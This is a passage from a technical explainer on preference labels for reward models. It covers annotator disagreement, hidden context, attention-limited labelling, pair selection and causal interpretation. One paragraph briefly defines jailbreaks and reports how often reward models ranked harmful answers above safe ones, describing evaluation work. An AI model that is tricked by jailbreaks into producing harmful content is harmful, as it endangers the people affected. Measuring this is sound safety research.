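|---|---|---|---|
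| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

An annotator who chooses whichever output is better on more criteria can produce a cycle. Output A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. Repeating the comparisons would give the same cycle because the annotator follows the same rule every time, and no single score per output can reproduce that cycle.

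Pooling labels can create a cycle even if no annotator's own labels contain one. If three people rank the outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains cycles in a language model's repeated answers as a mixture of several consistent orders. A developer should therefore check each annotator's labels for cycles before checking the combined data.

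### Four reasons for disagreement

| Cause | If the same person judges again | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The choice often changes | Attention checks, training, fewer tasks per session |
| Real differences between people | The choice stays the same | Recording who gave each label |
| A preference made up on the spot | The choice often changes, especially if the wording does | A clearer question, or leaving the pair out |
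| A difference nobody noticed | The choice changes, or follows something superficial | More time, or help with checking |

Two annotators may disagree in any of the four cases, so the agreement rate doesn't show which case it is. Having the same annotator judge the same comparison again separates real differences between people from the other cases, but careless answers and improvised ones still look much the same.

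Attention checks detect the most obvious carelessness. Broukhim and colleagues began each session by pairing a coherent response with a nonsensical one. Five of the 53 people reading text and seven of the 53 listening to audio preferred the nonsense. Someone who answers at random passes such a check half the time, so the true number of inattentive participants may have been twice the number who failed. The check also can't identify people who read well enough to spot nonsense but not a wrong date. Speed is a poor substitute for the check, because participants got faster during the session without their ratings drifting.

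### People who want different things

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the annotator is and which instructions they were following. In their example, the developer of a chatbot that helps students apply to college asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer answers without it, so training removes advice that the poorer students badly need.

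As a made-up example, suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and annoys everyone else by 1 point. If 20% of users are low-income students, including it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points per user. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels gives the response without it a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone cannot generally identify the output with the highest average value, even with unlimited data. The standard fit instead ranks outputs by Borda count, as described earlier. The two rankings agree under the mild condition that hidden context adds the same pattern of random variation to every output. They can differ when some outputs, such as the grant information, divide people more than others.

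The same paper proposes a way to detect hidden context. Its reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number, and the researchers calculate how much of the total variation the outputs explain. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the model explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness labels, 77% in the harmlessness labels and only 53% in the two combined.

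This conflict affected safety. On *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. The rate was 13% for another version of the new method, which marked down outputs with disputed scores. That version was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

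### Preferences made up on the spot

An annotator who has no opinion about a pair still has to click something. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that many labels arise this way. In a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, for example, people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four categories:

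| Category | Meaning | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The answer reflects a confusing task or careless reading | Fix the task or screen annotators |
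| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the person's values or tastes | Use for training |

In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, some participants rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

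The researchers classified 44 such cases, calling 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine. These proportions don't show how common each category is, because the researchers selected cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They also used the content to tell the first two categories apart, so their finding that inconsistent ratings of generic greetings were all non-attitudes follows largely from the definition. Because the data are ratings, some of the instability may come from people using the slider differently from day to day, which would not affect a comparison.

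Carelessness could also explain these inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with wording and content. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the same annotator rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. These patterns make pure carelessness less likely, although a tired annotator might also rely more on wording.

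Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful, on average, than consistent annotators did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is unknown whether removing them would produce a better reward model. If inconsistent annotators really do hold more permissive views, removing them discards those views along with the noise.

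Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeat tests don't detect when annotators interpret the same term differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean supportive. Both will repeat their choices reliably, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values, even though the developer only needs to rewrite the instructions.

### Differences nobody noticed

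An even split among annotators usually suggests that the two outputs are about equally good. It may also mean that one is much better but few annotators noticed why. For example, two explanations of a medicine may read equally well even though one gives a dangerous dose.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds this possibility to the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of preferring A to B become

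$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference, meaning the one that annotators would see if they processed all the relevant information. The multiplier $\beta$ represents attention and is zero if they miss the difference entirely. The default term $\eta$ covers influences such as display order or a liking for familiar formats. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the default is zero and attention is the same for every pair.

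If the default and attention $\beta$ are known, one label has Fisher information $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ about the true difference, where $p$ is the probability of choosing A. When choices are nearly even, halving attention cuts the information to about a quarter. The table shows three pairs with no default.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Share who pick the better output | Fisher information per label |
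|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 1 | 55% | 0.25 |
| Hidden | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.0025 |
| Clear | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.10 |

The labels for the close pair and the hidden pair look exactly alike. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better output with at most a 5% chance of error takes more than 80 labels for either pair. A mistake matters for the hidden pair but hardly at all for the close one. For the hidden pair, drawing annotators' attention to the difference would help far more than collecting more labels, since the bound falls to two labels with full attention.

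More data of the same kind can't show which situation applies. Xing proved that for any set of scores, some combination of attention and default values reproduces the observed choices exactly. Telling the explanations apart requires restrictions on those values or other evidence, such as response times or eye tracking.

### When every majority is right and the fit is wrong

Uneven attention can also put outputs in the wrong order. In Xing's example, outputs A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily notice the difference between B and C but struggle to see A's advantages. This could happen if B and C share the same wording except for an obvious error in C, while A takes a different approach that is slow to check.

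The table uses one of the settings Xing considers, in which the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Annotators judge each pair equally often.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Share who prefer the first output | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority prefers the better output in every pair, but the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model puts B first. B's easy win over C raises its score more than two narrow wins raise A's. When each pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks outputs by their total win rates, which are 1.28 for B and 1.20 for A. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more certain of the wrong order. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would put A first here, because it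 ignores the size of each majority.

In data like these, the strengths of the preferences are inconsistent, even though there is no cycle in the usual sense (A beats B, and both beat C). If each output had a single score, the log-odds around any loop would add up to zero, because each score would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Here they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4, or 2. Xing measures the inconsistency with the *cyclic share*, which is the share of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce. In this example it is 31%.

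### The test on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for the same pattern in public votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where each item was a language model rather than a single output. Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, leaving 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs among 32 models.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of that is unavoidable, because win rates from a limited number of votes never fit a set of scores perfectly. To estimate how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes of the same size from it. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them reached the observed level ($p$ = 0.008). Random error in the votes is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency.

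The effect is small, since a single score per model loses only about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for noise. The effect also depends on how the analysis treats ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened the result to $p$ = 0.06, and including pairs with fewer votes then made it statistically insignificant.

Xing does not claim that inattention caused the pattern. The votes combine many people and many prompts, and differences among either could produce the pattern even if no voter overlooked anything. Programmers might prefer one model and poets another, or the same model might win on code and lose on letters. The platform also chose which models to compare.

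Among the topics, coding had the highest cyclic share, at 8.1% against the 4.5% expected from noise. This fits the idea that code is hard to judge, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there was no excess for mathematics, where errors can be just as hard to spot.

To test for inattention more directly, a developer could take pairs on which annotators split almost evenly and have a second group from the same pool judge them with more time and a list of checked facts. If the second group also splits almost evenly, the outputs are probably close in quality or people's tastes differ. If 80% of the second group choose the same output, the first group missed something.

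## Choosing which outputs to compare on a fixed budget

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels has to choose which comparisons to spend them on. Developers usually sample two outputs from one model for each prompt, which wastes many labels because the two are often nearly the same. Making the candidates more varied helps most. Algorithms can then pick the most informative comparisons, but only from the contrasts that the candidates contain.

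### Where candidate outputs come from

Most developers sample several outputs from the model they are training. These samples show what the model would actually write, but they are often nearly identical. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four replies sampled from GPT-4o began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A choice between two such replies reveals almost nothing about what the user wants.

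Developers can also sample from several models. PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, used opening replies from 21 models. Another option is to ask a single model to write several deliberately different answers at once. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. For a user who was avoiding a task, it wrote one reply that treated the chat as a welcome break and another that offered to talk through the task.

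The model can also learn to recognise the source of each output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of outputs that a larger model had scored from 0 to 9. Pairing an output from the model in training with one from another model worked better than taking both from the same source. But results fell sharply when all the chosen outputs came from one source and all the rejected ones from the other.

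| Source of the chosen and rejected outputs | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Either source could supply either output | 29.4 |
| Chosen from the model in training, rejected from other models | 23.4 |
| Chosen from other models, rejected from the model in training | 15.9 |

He and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial signs of who wrote each output. This fits the earlier result that a Bradley-Terry score fitted to two separate sources measures how much more likely one source is than the other to write a given text. He and colleagues attribute the especially poor result in the last row to DPO lowering the probability of the model's own typical outputs in that case. Wider quality gaps in the one-sided pairs may also have contributed.

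### How far apart two outputs should be

Outputs of similar quality are hard to tell apart, so their labels are often wrong. If the score gaps in a set of pairs follow a bell curve centred on zero, an annotator who chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes will pick the better output 67% of the time when the standard deviation is 1, and 78% when it is 2. Sun, Shen and Ton point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that more varied outputs and more discerning annotators raise accuracy in exactly the same way.

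Accurate labels aren't always informative, though. A lopsided pair has low Fisher information, so its label gives a poor estimate of the gap between the two outputs. A reward model must also learn how much weight to give features that many outputs share, and a bigger difference in the feature helps with this. Suppose quality depends on one feature, and each unit adds one point to the score. If two outputs differ by $z$ units, one label has Fisher information $z^2p(1-p)$ about the weight.

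| Score gap | Share who pick the better output | Information about the gap | Information about the feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The best pair for learning the weight has a gap of about 2.4, so annotators usually, but not always, agree on it. If annotators are careless and answer at random 10% of the time, the best gap falls to about 2, and a pair 4 points apart loses over three quarters of its information.

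This calculation assumes the outputs differ in only one feature. In practice, a much better output is often also longer, better organised and more confident, and any of these could explain a clear preference for it. A close pair is more likely to differ in only one or two ways, but its label is noisier.

He and colleagues also found that moderate score gaps worked best. Models trained on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points averaged 1.3 points higher across the benchmarks than models trained on pairs 1 point apart, and 5.4 points higher than models trained on pairs at least 4 points apart. Overall quality mattered even more. With the same mix of gaps, pairs whose chosen output scored at least 8 did 9.4 points better than pairs whose chosen output scored 6 or less. The output scores came from an AI judge that had already read every output. To select pairs this way, a developer buying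 human labels would need a cheap first estimate of the scores, perhaps from an existing reward model.

### Evidence that ordinary samples are too alike

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary sampling produces enough variety to reveal differences in people's values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples nationally representative on several characteristics. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers hand-selected three answers to cover both ends and the middle of one dimension of values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3.

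Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and established customs, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People's choices varied widely along both dimensions in every country. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and nearly all the results fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. The models' range covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

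That comparison leaves out every case in which someone picked the ordinary Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The survey therefore shows that people differ when they choose among distinct answers, but it doesn't show that most people dislike the ordinary one.

The sets that annotators would see also lack variety. On average across the models, only 15% of ordinary sets of four answers contained one that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, did not reliably increase the variety.

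The remedy was a one-line instruction to write four responses "that represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because each answer in a set makes similar ones less likely. Now 60% of sets included an answer that leaned traditional and 53% included one that leaned towards survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither.

To see whether this mattered for training, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. One used ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, one used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one used deliberately varied answers from Llama 3.3. A GPT-4o judge labelled each dataset by one value at a time, so the researchers knew which preference the training should recover. The table shows how often a small Llama model trained with DPO beat its original version on that value, where 50% means it learned nothing.

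| Preference to learn | One model, ordinary samples | 21 models | One model, varied samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model given a different instruction produced far more useful contrasts than 21 models without it. The same was true for most of the other training methods. In one exception, the researchers only showed the small model ten examples of preferred answers, and its win rate on survival values was 43% with varied candidates and 49% with PRISM's.

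The test favoured the remedy, since the instruction asked for diverse values and the researchers measured values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem. The same AI judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the candidates, but not how well it would learn from human labels.

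### Community Alignment and PRISM

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect *Community Alignment*, an open dataset of preferences from the same five countries.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Opening answers | Independent samples from 21 models | Three varied answers and one ordinary one, all from Llama 3.3 |
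| Later answers | Samples from the model the person preferred at the start | Four varied answers from Llama 3.3 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM narrows the choice as a conversation goes on, because every later answer comes from one model. Community Alignment keeps offering contrasting answers, but all are in one model's style. Its ordinary opening answer also had a separate instruction to be short, so annotators who tend to pick that answer may simply like brevity.

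Annotators in Community Alignment picked only the best of four answers. When the answers are equally good, that choice gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise labels. Naming the worst as well would have raised this to 3.6. The varied answers made each choice more informative, but the format still left out much of what annotators had learned by reading all four.

### Active selection, one label at a time

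*Active selection* uses the labels collected so far to choose the next comparison. It starts with a rough estimate of each output's score and of how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm then predicts how much labelling each available pair would reduce the uncertainty. An annotator labels the pair with the largest predicted reduction, the developer refits the scores, and the process repeats.

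If the current estimate of a score gap has variance $v$, one more label reduces it to approximately

$$\frac{v}{1 + p(1-p)\,v}$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first output. The table applies this to three invented pairs.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Variance now | Variance after one label | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 5% |
| A against C | 0.5 | 2 | 1.36 | 32% |
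| A against D | 4 | 2 | 1.93 | 3% |

The next label should go to A against C. The result for A against B is the hardest to predict, but only because the developer already knows the two are almost equally good. For A against D, the winner is nearly certain, so a label would reveal little about the size of the gap. A good selection rule should therefore depend on both how close two outputs appear and how well the developer already knows the gap between them.

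Refitting the model after every label would leave annotators waiting, so a practical system would select pairs in batches. Each batch needs some variety, because the pairs that look best individually may all provide the same information.

### Planning all the comparisons in advance

*D-optimal design*, a method from statistics, can choose the whole set of comparisons before anyone labels anything. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, apply it to rankings of $K$ outputs. They describe each output by a list of numbers $x$, such as the values a language model computes from its text, and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. The design gives each possible set $S$ of $K$ outputs a share $\pi(S)$ of the budget, and chooses the shares to make the determinant of this matrix as large as possible:

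$$V = \sum_S \pi(S) \sum_{(j,k) \in S} (x_j - x_k)(x_j - x_k)^{\top}$$

A large determinant means the comparisons measure every combination of features reasonably well. For example, suppose outputs differ only in accuracy and length. If the more accurate output in every pair is longer by the same amount, each difference is $(1, 1)$ and the determinant is zero. If the more accurate output is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the differences are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the determinant is 1. D-optimal design would select the balanced set because its labels can separate the effects of the two features.

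The formula contains no labels or scores, so the developer can compute the design in advance. But the formula favours large differences in features even when annotators would find the choice obvious.

There are often too many possible sets of answers to compute the best design directly. Choosing ten answers from 100, for example, gives about 17 trillion sets. Thekumparampil and colleagues instead improve the design gradually. At each step, their algorithm searches a random sample of sets for the one whose differences the current design measures worst, then moves some of the budget to it. In one test, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes, although about 100 were usually enough.

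The researchers tested the method on collections of questions and answers, using simulated annotators whose choices followed the Plackett-Luce model. With budgets of 100 to 1,000 comparisons of two or three answers, the designed sets produced more accurate rankings than sets chosen at random or by clustering. On a random sample of 30,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, each with seven answers, they report needing roughly a tenth as many labels. The method also beat random selection when the answers came from existing rankings of 100 search results per question.

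In the first test, the annotators behaved exactly as the method assumed, and in the second, the existing rankings contained no random errors. The tests measured how well the algorithm ordered answers, not whether a language model improved. Larger sets gave better results for the same number of questions, but annotators would take longer to judge each set.

### Tournaments

Sports organisers face a similar problem when they have too many players for everyone to play everyone else. In a Swiss tournament, they pair players at random in the first round and match players with similar running scores in each later round. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested this idea on 100 simulated items, measuring how closely each method's estimated scores matched the true ones.

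*Swiss InfoGain*, the best of the main methods tested, prioritizes pairs with the highest $p(1-p)$ and stops when no informative pairs remain. The others were Bradley-Terry with random pairs and a Borda count after comparing every pair.

| Comparisons of 100 items | Result |
|---|---|
| About 500 to 550 | Swiss tournaments beat Bradley-Terry with random pairs |
| Up to about 15,000 | Swiss InfoGain is best over most of the range |
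| Above 15,000 | The Borda count with every pair compared is best |
| Above 17,500 | Bradley-Terry with random pairs overtakes Swiss InfoGain |
| About 20,000 | Bradley-Terry matches the Borda count |

Swiss InfoGain's budget is unclear. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos put it at about 550 comparisons in one experiment and just under 2,500 on average in the other. Their headline savings of 83% and 86% fit the larger figure, so the method's advantage at very small budgets is uncertain. However, the ordinary Swiss tournament, using about 500 comparisons, also beat random pairs.

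The pairing rule uses only how unpredictable the result is. It would choose A against B in the earlier example, where one more label adds almost nothing, so a rule that also used the uncertainty in the estimates might do better. The Borda count probably wins at large budgets more because of the balanced schedule than because of the scoring, since Bradley-Terry would rank the items the same way if every pair were compared equally often.

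The setting is artificial for training a reward model, because it has 100 items that can all be compared with each other, whereas a typical prompt has between two and nine outputs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present tournaments as a way to collect better data, not as a replacement for a reward model, which must also score outputs that nobody has compared. Tournaments are better suited to ranking many models, or many candidate answers to one important prompt.

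### Another label on the same pair, or a new pair

A developer with money for three labels can have three people judge one pair or have one person judge each of three pairs. If each label is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84$$

The majority verdict from three labels on the same pair carries 0.37 bits of information, while three labels on different pairs carry 0.57 bits in total. Labelling new pairs is therefore the better use of the budget if the aim is to learn as much as possible about which outputs are better.

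| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a majority of three | Bits from the majority | Bits from three different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 84% | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.82 | 1.59 |

Part of the loss comes from keeping only the majority verdict. A 3–0 result is more reliable than a 2–1 result, and recording the split raises the information from 0.37 to 0.45 bits per pair. Buying the third label only when the first two disagree saves labels without changing any verdict. At 75% accuracy, the first two disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so the average falls to 2.4 labels per pair. Each label then yields 0.16 bits, still less than the 0.19 bits from labelling a new pair.

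Repeats are still worthwhile for a test set, where wrong labels would make a good reward model appear inaccurate. They are also useful when suitable pairs are rare or the outputs are expensive to produce, for example if each one records several hours of work by an AI agent. Repeats are also needed to measure how reliable annotators are or how much they disagree about a particular prompt.

Community Alignment collected its overlapping labels to study such disagreement. With ten annotators, the estimated share who prefer an answer has a standard error of about 16 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. Ten labels can therefore distinguish a near-consensus from an even split, but not a 60% majority from a 50% one. Repeats don't become less valuable for measuring that share or the size of a score gap, because three independent labels on one pair have three times the Fisher information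 of one.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

When outputs to the same prompt are too alike, the developer can have annotators compare outputs to different prompts. For example, an annotator sees a question about flu with its answer and a request for a poem with the resulting poem, and decides which output better does what its prompt asked. These comparisons also help show how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another, which same-prompt comparisons can't determine.

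Sun and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions about how scores vary, cross-prompt pairs have larger score gaps on average and hence more accurate labels. They tested this on two Anthropic datasets with outputs from six models. To simulate an annotator, they used an existing reward model with errors added, which produced 40,000 labels. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels were better at selecting the best of 500 outputs than those trained on same-prompt labels.

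A further test found that cross-prompt pairs help most when outputs for the same prompt vary too little. For each prompt, the researchers generated and ranked ten outputs, then kept either the middle two or the best and worst. Training on same-prompt pairs often failed with the middle two, and adding cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. Adding them made little difference with the best and worst. The gaps between randomly sampled outputs were about as small as those between the middle two, which suggests that ordinary preference data also has too little variety.

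The simulated annotator could compare a flu answer with a poem as easily as it compared two poems, but people may find the flu answer and the poem harder to compare. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected 2,000 human comparisons, with two annotators for each.

| Outputs | Agreement, same prompt | Agreement, different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69% | 62% |
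| Chatbot answers | 70% | 69% |

Agreement fell for summaries and stayed about the same for chatbot answers, though it should have risen if larger gaps made the choices easier. Reading also takes longer because an annotator has to read two posts instead of one. An annotator might also favour a summary because its post was more interesting, which would make the prompt another possible explanation for the choice.

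DPO can't use cross-prompt labels unchanged, because $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and no longer cancels. Bansal and colleagues replace the probability of an output given its prompt with the joint probability of the prompt and output. A model trained this way had a higher win rate than one trained with DPO, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. Most of the labels came from GPT-3.5. Since both the labels and the loss changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the cross-prompt labels contributed.

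### Outputs that share a beginning

A developer can also make outputs more comparable by having them start with the same text. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, generated outputs as a tree. The model writes one answer, then repeatedly goes back to an earlier point and writes a different continuation until the tree is full. Two branches might share the first half of a maths solution and then take different next steps. The annotator treats the shared part as context and judges only what follows.

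The researchers built datasets of about 20,000 pairs for dialogue, school maths and dialogue summaries, and used GPT-4 to label them. They trained one reward model on trees and another on independent samples, then used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 also compared the results.

| Task | Win rate of tree-based training over independent sampling | Reduction in text to judge |
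|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 74% | 26% |
| School maths | 63% | 25% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | Less than 1% |
| Average | 65% | 21% |

The last column assumes that annotators skip the shared beginning. If they read it, the average saving is only 9%, and summaries take longer than with independent sampling. Judging unfinished branches would save more, but reward models did better when the data contained only complete answers.

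Trees have a narrower advantage in theory than the experiments might suggest. Qiu and colleagues derive how uncertainty falls as the dataset grows, and find that trees do better only when the task is highly diverse and labels are scarce. In highly diverse tasks, independent sampling does better once the model can generalise between similar answers with very little uncertainty. In less diverse tasks, the two methods improve at the same rate.

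When two outputs share a beginning, whatever decided the choice between them must involve the text after they diverge, although that text may still differ in accuracy, length and tone at once.

### What better selection cannot fix

No selection method makes annotators more attentive. In the earlier example of a hidden pair, few annotators noticed that one output was much better, so their choices split almost evenly. An active algorithm that assumes full attention would treat that split as a close contest and overestimate the information in the next label a hundredfold. It could then use much of its budget on the pairs where annotators learn least, unless the developer limits repeats or gives annotators more help with those pairs.

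Selection can also change the result when no single score per output fits annotators' preferences, because the scores then depend on how often annotators compare each pair. An active algorithm sets those frequencies, so two developers with the same annotators and outputs could get different winners. A developer can check for this by also having annotators label some randomly chosen pairs.

Selection also cannot separate two features that are perfectly correlated across the whole pool of candidates. Suppose every gain in accuracy comes with an equal gain in length. A reward model that gives 2 points for accuracy and none for length then makes the same predictions as one that gives 2 points for length and none for accuracy. This is the case where the determinant was zero, and it stays zero whichever pairs the developer chooses. If the correlation is 0.95 instead, random pairs need roughly ten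 times as many labels to separate the two features as they would if the features were uncorrelated. Active selection can then help by finding pairs in which accuracy and length don't rise together. With a perfect correlation there are no such pairs, so the developer has to write new candidates, such as short correct answers and long wrong ones.

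## Why a label does not show which difference earned it

When an annotator picks the correct, friendly answer to the flu question over the blunt, wrong one, the label records a single judgement about two whole outputs. The developer may also want to know which feature earned the choice, such as accuracy, length or tone, and which part of the text did, such as the sentence about viruses or the reassurance at the end, but the label doesn't show either.

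A developer can know which passage decided a choice without knowing which quality of it mattered, or know the quality without knowing the passage. An annotator might point to "Ask your doctor for amoxicillin" as the reason for rejecting output B, but the objection could be that the sentence is wrong or that it is curt. If the developer knows only that accuracy decided the choice, they still don't know which of several claims the annotator noticed.

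### One score, many explanations

The standard loss depends only on the gap between two total scores, so points for accuracy and points for length can fit a label equally well. In DPO, an output's score is the sum of how much training has raised each of its tokens' log-probabilities. The loss therefore pushes up every token in the chosen output equally hard, whether it belongs to the explanation of viruses or to a filler phrase, and pushes down every token in the rejected output equally hard, including the sensible words "your doctor". The tokens' log-probabilities change by different amounts because the tokens share the network's parameters, but the label doesn't identify which words mattered.

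### Ten useful comparisons out of a hundred

If the more accurate output is also the longer one in 90 of a developer's 100 comparisons, only the other 10 can distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for length.

| Comparisons | Number | Wins for the more accurate output | Wins for the longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate output is longer | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| More accurate output is shorter | 10 | 6 | 4 |
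| All | 100 | 87 | 85 |

The rule "pick the more accurate output" matches 87 labels, and "pick the longer output" matches 85. Annotators chose the more accurate output in 6 of the 10 comparisons where the rules conflict, but the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 26% to 88%. In such comparisons, annotators might usually prefer the longer output, or almost always prefer the more accurate one.

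A Bradley-Terry fit has the same problem. If being more accurate adds $w_a$ points and being longer adds $w_l$, the 90 comparisons measure $w_a + w_l$ and the 10 measure $w_a - w_l$. The best estimates are 1.30 for accuracy and 0.90 for length. Even if the sum is exactly right, the weights within the interval range from 0.58 to 2.09 for accuracy and from 0.11 to 1.62 for length. Measuring the win rate in conflicting pairs to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 such pairs, or 1,000 comparisons from this source.

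Real data are harder to interpret because the outputs in those ten pairs also differ in other ways. If the short, accurate answers are mostly blunt, some may have lost because of their tone.

### What a causal reading of the labels requires

Asking which feature earned a choice means asking what the annotator would have chosen if that feature had been different. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse such questions with *potential outcomes*, a framework also used to study medical treatments. In a drug trial, each patient has one potential outcome with the drug and another without it, but researchers see only one. In preference labelling, the treatment is a prompt with two outputs, and the outcome is the choice. When an annotator picked the long answer about flu, nobody observed what the same annotator would have chosen if that answer had given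 the same facts in one line.

The labels can stand in for these unobserved choices under three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the choice the annotator would make for the pair they saw.
- **Unconfoundedness:** which comparisons people see is unrelated to what they would choose.
- **Positivity:** every possible prompt and pair of outputs has some chance of appearing.

Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts, since most appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features, assuming that every combination of a limited set of features has some chance of occurring. They also assume that this set captures everything that affects the score. A reward model can then predict the choice between two new outputs from earlier outputs with the same features. If the set leaves out a feature that matters, the model may attribute its effect to another feature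 that often occurs with it.

The combinations have to include features of the prompt, because the best length differs between a summary and a story. Some combinations are rare in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the examples of informal answers to professional questions, and of answers that are both complete and succinct. They note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since data from several sources may make it possible to separate features under weaker conditions.

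### A test with two features that rarely conflict

To see what happens when some combinations are rare, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose outputs have separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They created preference labels with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying how strongly the gaps in the two scores were correlated, and trained reward models on only the texts and the labels.

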